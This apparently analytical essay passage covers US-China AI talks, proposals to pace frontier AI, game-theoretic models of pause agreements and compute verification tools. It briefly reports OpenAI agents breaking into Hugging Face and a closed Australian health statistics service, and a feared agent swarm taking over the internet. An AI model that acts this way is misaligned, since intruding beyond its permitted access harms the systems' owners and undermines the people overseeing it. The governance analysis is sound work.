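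### Coe and Vaynman on the danger of openness

Repeated play works only if each side can see whether the other has cheated. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this requirement often makes an agreement impossible. Two rivals could save a great deal by agreeing to arm less, but each would need to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating. The same information may show it where those forces are weak and how to attack them. If a state can't safely reveal as much as its rival needs to see, they make no deal, even though both would like one.

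In the 1990s, for example, Iraq's Saddam Hussein had to admit United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons, but inspections could also reveal how the regime protected itself. American intelligence used the inspections to learn about Iraq's security services. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed buildings belonging to those services.

The same problem could arise with military AI. Suppose a limit on it would be worth 5 to each country, and neither would sign without at least a 60 percent chance of catching a breach. Counting data centres would reveal nothing dangerous but would catch only 20 percent of breaches. Inspecting the software would catch 90 percent, but the rival would learn how to disable the software, a loss of 8. With these invented numbers, counting data centres catches too few breaches, and inspecting software does more harm than the limit is worth.

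The agreements between the United States and China so far require very little openness. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system or see whether a human approved a strike. This record fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, but a less comforting reading is that the two governments have mostly promised things nobody can check. The incident channel is an exception because each side decides what to reveal, but an honest alert would still tell the rival what a model can do and which safeguards failed. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested in EconoTimes that the wider dialogue might start with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive.

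The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit arms in 1972 because satellites let each check the other's compliance. Proposals for a verified pause in AI development need a similar check that works without exposing the models themselves.

Coe and Vaynman's argument explains what the talks leave out better than it explains their timing, because openness was just as dangerous in 2025, when there were no talks, as in 2026.

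### Explaining the timing

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models does not explain why the two governments' talks started and stopped when they did. The Geneva talks took place when Chinese models had just ended their longest recorded lag, 14 months. DeepSeek's R1 then brought China much closer in January 2025, but more than a year passed without government talks. Chinese commentators say Washington asked for the 2026 talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries for its new AI organisation in July (Asia Times (2026)). But China had announced the agreement to talk in May, two months before that signing and the release of Kimi K3. A small gap may still be a background reason for talks, since a leader that is only months ahead can't deal with the dangers of AI alone.

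Frightening incidents explain the content of the September agreement better than they explain the decision in May to hold talks. In May, by China's account, the two governments agreed only to talk, but by September they were setting up a channel for communicating about incidents. In between, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in June another OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. Both incidents came too late to explain the decision in May. An earlier one could have influenced it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. But an attack by one of the parties could just as easily have discouraged talks. Officials might also have proposed the channel without any incident, since they could copy the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

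Trade bargaining best explains why the leaders met when they did in 2026, but it doesn't explain why they put AI on the agenda. Trade negotiators ran the talks, with Bessent leading for the United States, and the leaders met while a truce on tariffs and rare earths was close to expiring. Yet the Geneva talks on AI went ahead on the day Biden raised tariffs, and a year of trade talks in 2025 produced no AI dialogue.

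Domestic politics may fill part of that gap. A vague agreement on AI requires little of either leader and gives both something to announce when trade talks stall. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September. In November, just after Trump's party lost the midterm elections, Bessent named no specific results on trade but called the understanding on military AI a major achievement. The election loss can't explain the agreements of May and September, though Trump may already have wanted successes to show voters.

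The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations accounts for the September talks. Kimi K3 was released and China's AI organisation was founded on 16 July, five days before Reuters reported the planned talks. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July, and the trade truce was due to expire in November. Any of these could have made American officials keener to talk, and neither government has published its internal discussions.

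The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses but the AI dialogue continues, trade was probably not the main reason for the dialogue. If the dialogue stops too, it was probably part of the trade bargain, even if the officials involved were sincerely worried about accidents.

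## When rivals can slow down together

The talks between the United States and China have not dealt with the speed of AI development, but in 2026 some of the people building AI began to ask for ways to limit it. They call this pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up with. The main obstacle is that each company or country expects its rival to carry on if it slows down alone. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 cover when rivals would hold back anyway and how long an agreement to pause could last.

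### The proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by mid-September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not call for a slowdown itself. They argued that companies and countries were under too much pressure to slow down alone.

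Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He wrote that companies must now improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had seen little use for the extra time, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

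Amodei's proposal had three steps and did not include a halt to training models. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other heads of AI companies soon supported Amodei's call, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

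The most detailed proposal for a pause between the United States and China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July as part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in data centres that inspectors audit. All AI research becomes public, and each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

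Some critics think pacing would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could have this effect. When Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Amodei's essay gives these critics some support, because he promises that coordinated pacing would preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Plan A is less open to this criticism, since dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders.

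The other common objection is that a pause would let a rival take the lead. Aschenbrenner, the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen have all made versions of this argument. Making research public would not reassure them, and the US government would be hard to persuade to allow it. But China would be unlikely to accept an agreement that froze the American lead, so a pause needs terms that both the leader and the follower prefer to a race.

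### Two rivals and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rivals would slow down without being forced to. They model profit-maximising companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), whereas in most models of safety races each player chooses only once how much safety to give up.

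Safety improves at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. The safety threshold at any date is the highest capability that is still safe. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable player stays at or below the threshold. Once that player passes it, both players face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk may grow as AI gets further ahead of safety.

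At full speed, a player's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by *β*, which is smaller than *α*. Suppose the players are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but they leave safety behind. If both slow down to *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), with no risk. Slowing down together therefore costs each of them

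(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

in growth. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more. Its own progress adds less to its profits, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so the cost is

(1 − *g*)*α*

Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the effective hazard, the constant chance of disaster per unit of time that would make racing from the threshold as harmful as the actual, possibly rising, risk does. If the effective hazard is below the first cost, racing is an equilibrium and the players cannot keep pacing together. If it is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If it is above the second cost, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

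With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. To see what they mean for a leader, suppose it is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and that the players discount future profits at a rate of 3. The leader can race at once, or it can slow down to the speed of safety and let the follower draw level. The table gives the value of all its future profits for each unit of profit it earns now:

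| Effective hazard | Race at once | Wait, and the follower then slows down too | Wait, and the follower keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

The leader races at 0.3 and waits at 1.2, whatever it expects the follower to do. At 0.9, much as in a stag hunt, waiting is best only if the follower will slow down once it has caught up. A 17 percent chance of this is enough to justify waiting, because the leader loses only 0.005 by waiting if the follower never slows down and gains 0.025 if it does.

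The units are arbitrary. If one unit of time is ten years, a hazard of 0.9 is about 9 percent a year, the lead of 0.1 is a year of progress at full speed, and the follower needs two years to close it.

### Why a leader may wait

In this model, the leader lets its rival catch up because a follower has no reason to slow down while it is behind. Only the more capable player creates any risk, so the follower's progress brings it profits and endangers nobody. Once the follower is level, any further advance would take AI past the safety threshold and put its own profits at risk, so it too has a reason to slow down.

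This is worthwhile only if the lead is small. With the numbers above, a leader more than about three years ahead would do better to race than to start waiting immediately. A leader would also race if AI were already far more capable than was safe, because safety would take too long to catch up.

Faster safety research helps in this model, because rivals then give up less by slowing down to the speed of safety. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out a permanent race. Fierce rivalry can help too. If *β* were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because rivals who gain mostly at each other's expense lose little when both slow down. But the upper threshold would stay at 1, so neither would be any more willing to slow down alone.

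The argument for waiting is weaker for countries than for companies. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to give up its lead to gain a partner, and Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include such an advantage. A follower's AI might also be dangerous before it catches up. In the model, both players always know where the safety threshold is, but nobody can say today how capable an AI can be before it becomes unsafe. On the other hand, the only cost of a disaster in the model is the players' own lost profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down.

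### Hidden progress

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, the model earns no profit, creates no risk and is hidden from the other player.

A player can break an agreement to slow down by racing in secret. When its rival notices and starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the cheater keeps the lead it has built up. The longer the rival takes to notice, the larger this lead and the greater the temptation to cheat.

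The delay an agreement can survive depends on the risk. With the earlier numbers, and assuming the hazard is constant once AI is above the safety threshold, pacing works with delays of up to six years at a hazard of 0.9. At 0.6, just above the lower threshold, it fails if the delay is longer than about ten and a half months. At very high risk the delay doesn't matter, because neither player wants to race.

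Fudenberg and Koh conclude that rivals could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to evaluators who work inside the company. This conclusion supports Amodei's first step, but it is harder to apply between the United States and China because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected country.

### How a follower catches up with a leader that slows down

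*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month, so the follower learns faster from the leader the further behind it is.

Call the gap *G* and the leader's speed *ν*. The follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, so the gap changes at the rate

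d*G*/d*t* = *ν* − *a* − *δG*

It stops changing when the right side is zero, which gives the resting gap:

*G*\* = (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*

A gap wider than this shrinks, because diffusion is then faster than the leader can offset. A narrower one grows. Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, and the leader is 20 points ahead:

| Leader's speed | Resting gap | What happens to the 20-point gap |
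|---|---|---|
| 3 points a month | 20 points | Stays the same |
| 1.5 points a month | 5 points | Shrinks towards 5 points |
| 0.5 points a month | −5 points | The follower overtakes after 16 months |
| 0 (halted) | −10 points | The follower overtakes after 11 months |

A leader can therefore slow down and stay ahead for good, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. But as its lead shrinks, it has less time to react. The follower would need 11 months to catch a leader that stopped with a 20-point lead, but only four months if the lead were 5 points.

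When the leader advances 3 points a month, a 20-point gap is a lag of 6.7 months. If the leader halts, the follower takes longer than that to catch up, because it gains less from diffusion as the gap closes and is eventually left with only its own slower research.

In the full model, research also speeds up as AI gets better and as compute grows. Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and that it would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. Together they imply that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, so its accuracy depends on those two figures. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close a halted leader's six-month lead in just 4.4 months, because it would have more compute than the leader had when making the same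 progress.

Gan's model also covers the case where a leader risks losing its lead by pausing alone. In the main scenario, pausing for the full 12 months while continuing safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced AI. If the other country's project carries on regardless, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent.

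Some rules that slow only one country do harm. A cap on the leader's monthly risk makes its own project safer, but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up with weaker precautions. An agreement among democracies alone, Amodei's second step, could also raise the total risk if it used such a rule. Protecting research secrets would give the leader more time. Halving the diffusion of research to the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3.

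### The agreement clock

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The later the follower secretly resumed its research, the more chips it would have and the faster it would catch up. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it did so after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

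The other country must discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. Gan asks whether the monitoring this requires is worth paying for, and gives each country these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| The country cheats and its rival responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A cheat gets 3.2 if it succeeds and falls back to the race payoff of 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. Honest pausing is worth 2.5, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive:

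0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Reaching 32 percent takes more intensive monitoring when there is less time to detect anything. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the money runs out when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. That happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Different terms move the date:

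| Terms of the agreement | Shortest catch-up time it can survive | Both countries can support it until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both do equal safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan supposes that it cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the agreement more worth keeping. The pause is due to end after 36 months, so a country that cheated after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before both restarted. The figure for cheaper monitoring therefore does not mean that cooperation fails in month 31.8.

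All these dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They also depend on the assumption that the leader would need 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive advantage, however much compute it had. If growing compute shortened the leader's time too, the main example would last only until month 12.4.

The clock also runs only because compute keeps growing. In this model, a treaty that stopped both countries from adding chips would stop the clock, though they would have to give up much more.

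A detection rate of 32 percent makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheats anyway would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would pay for at the start of the pause.

A higher risk of catastrophe can make a pause harder to enforce. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent risk if both countries race, but the scenario in the same paper puts it at 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by joining the race. The follower knows this, so nothing deters it from cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement then works for only about four months, because monitoring has become too expensive by month 10.4.

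Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that more risk always favours pacing. When the risk is very high, the leader in their model slows down in its own interest, so no threat is needed.

### Whether a close race is easier to pause

Neither model shows that rivals will slow down, because mutual racing is always an equilibrium in Gan's game and is also one in Fudenberg and Koh's model unless the risk is high. Even with good terms, restraint therefore requires each country to expect the other to comply. Both models also imply that rivals can sustain restraint more easily if they detect cheating sooner and make faster progress on safety.

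Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's differ over what happens when the rivals are close. In Fudenberg and Koh's, two players can pace together once they are level, so a leader must first give up its lead. In Gan's, a close follower makes agreement harder because it needs so little time to get ahead. A follower with equal compute, six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. In the main example, an agreement is possible only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so this follower rules one out. At half the monitoring cost, an agreement could start but would last only about five months.

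The difference comes mostly from what a cheat can win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheat earns higher profits for as long as its lead lasts and no disaster occurs. In Gan's, a country that overtakes its paused rival gains a strategic position that the rival cannot win back. Gan points out that this permanence is an assumption. A follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

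If a temporary lead is decisive, Gan's main example is probably too optimistic about the United States and China. Its six-month lag fits most estimates for 2026, but the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so this corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has roughly a tenth as much compute as the United States, which would give it 32 percent of the leader's speed. Gan finds that an agreement would last until month 8 if the follower had 27 percent of the leader's speed, and until month 2.5 if it had 42 percent. A five-year pause like Plan A's would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, a limit on new chips, or both.

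### What verification could supply today

A government checking a pause has to find out whether the data centres it knows about are running only what the rules allow, and whether the other country has any that the government doesn't know about.

Both are questions about compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to check, because nobody can build frontier AI without large amounts of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable ways to check an agreement, but warns of severe political difficulties in checking mobile devices such as weapons. The rule on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would therefore be harder to check than a pause in training large models.

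The simplest method for known data centres is to turn them off. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. David is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but the tools' developers also describe them as pilots.

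One of these tools checks what chips were used for by rerunning some of their work. A device on the network cables, called a tap, records what goes into and out of the chips. The operator declares what each job was, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether the results match the recorded ones. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of the jobs were forbidden training and the inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one forbidden job.

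*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which neither country has to trust the other's chips. Inspectors rerun the computing work on computers with no outside connection, so they can report whether the work followed the rules without taking a copy of the model. If the isolation holds, this could ease the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

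The work is at an early stage, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers doing it. One company is building a pilot system for repeating calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has reason to be optimistic because it sells this kind of engineering. A single rack is also much smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

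As a simpler first step, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that almost any form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs these audited reports, because a developer could evade nearly any rule by using unmonitored compute. The reports would first show whether companies were keeping their promises at home, but American and Chinese officials would still need auditors whom both trusted.

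Undeclared data centres are the harder problem. Satellites can find a very large one, but a country could spread the work over many small sites, so inspectors would have to account for the chips themselves, from the factory onwards. Engineers could design chips that report roughly where they are, although anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Chips already in use are even harder to account for. Nobody knows how many of them smugglers have brought into China, and Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain by more chips than a frontier training run needs.

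These gaps may not rule out a pause, since on Gan's figures a 32 percent chance of detection within a year would deter cheating at the start. Inspectors, satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might together provide that chance. The more immediate problem is how much each country would lose from a pause that has to begin with a shutdown. Gan puts each country's loss from pausing at 0.2. If closing data centres to ordinary customers raised it to 0.6, the agreement could survive only if the follower needed at least 17 months to catch up. The follower needs 12, so the two countries would not sign.
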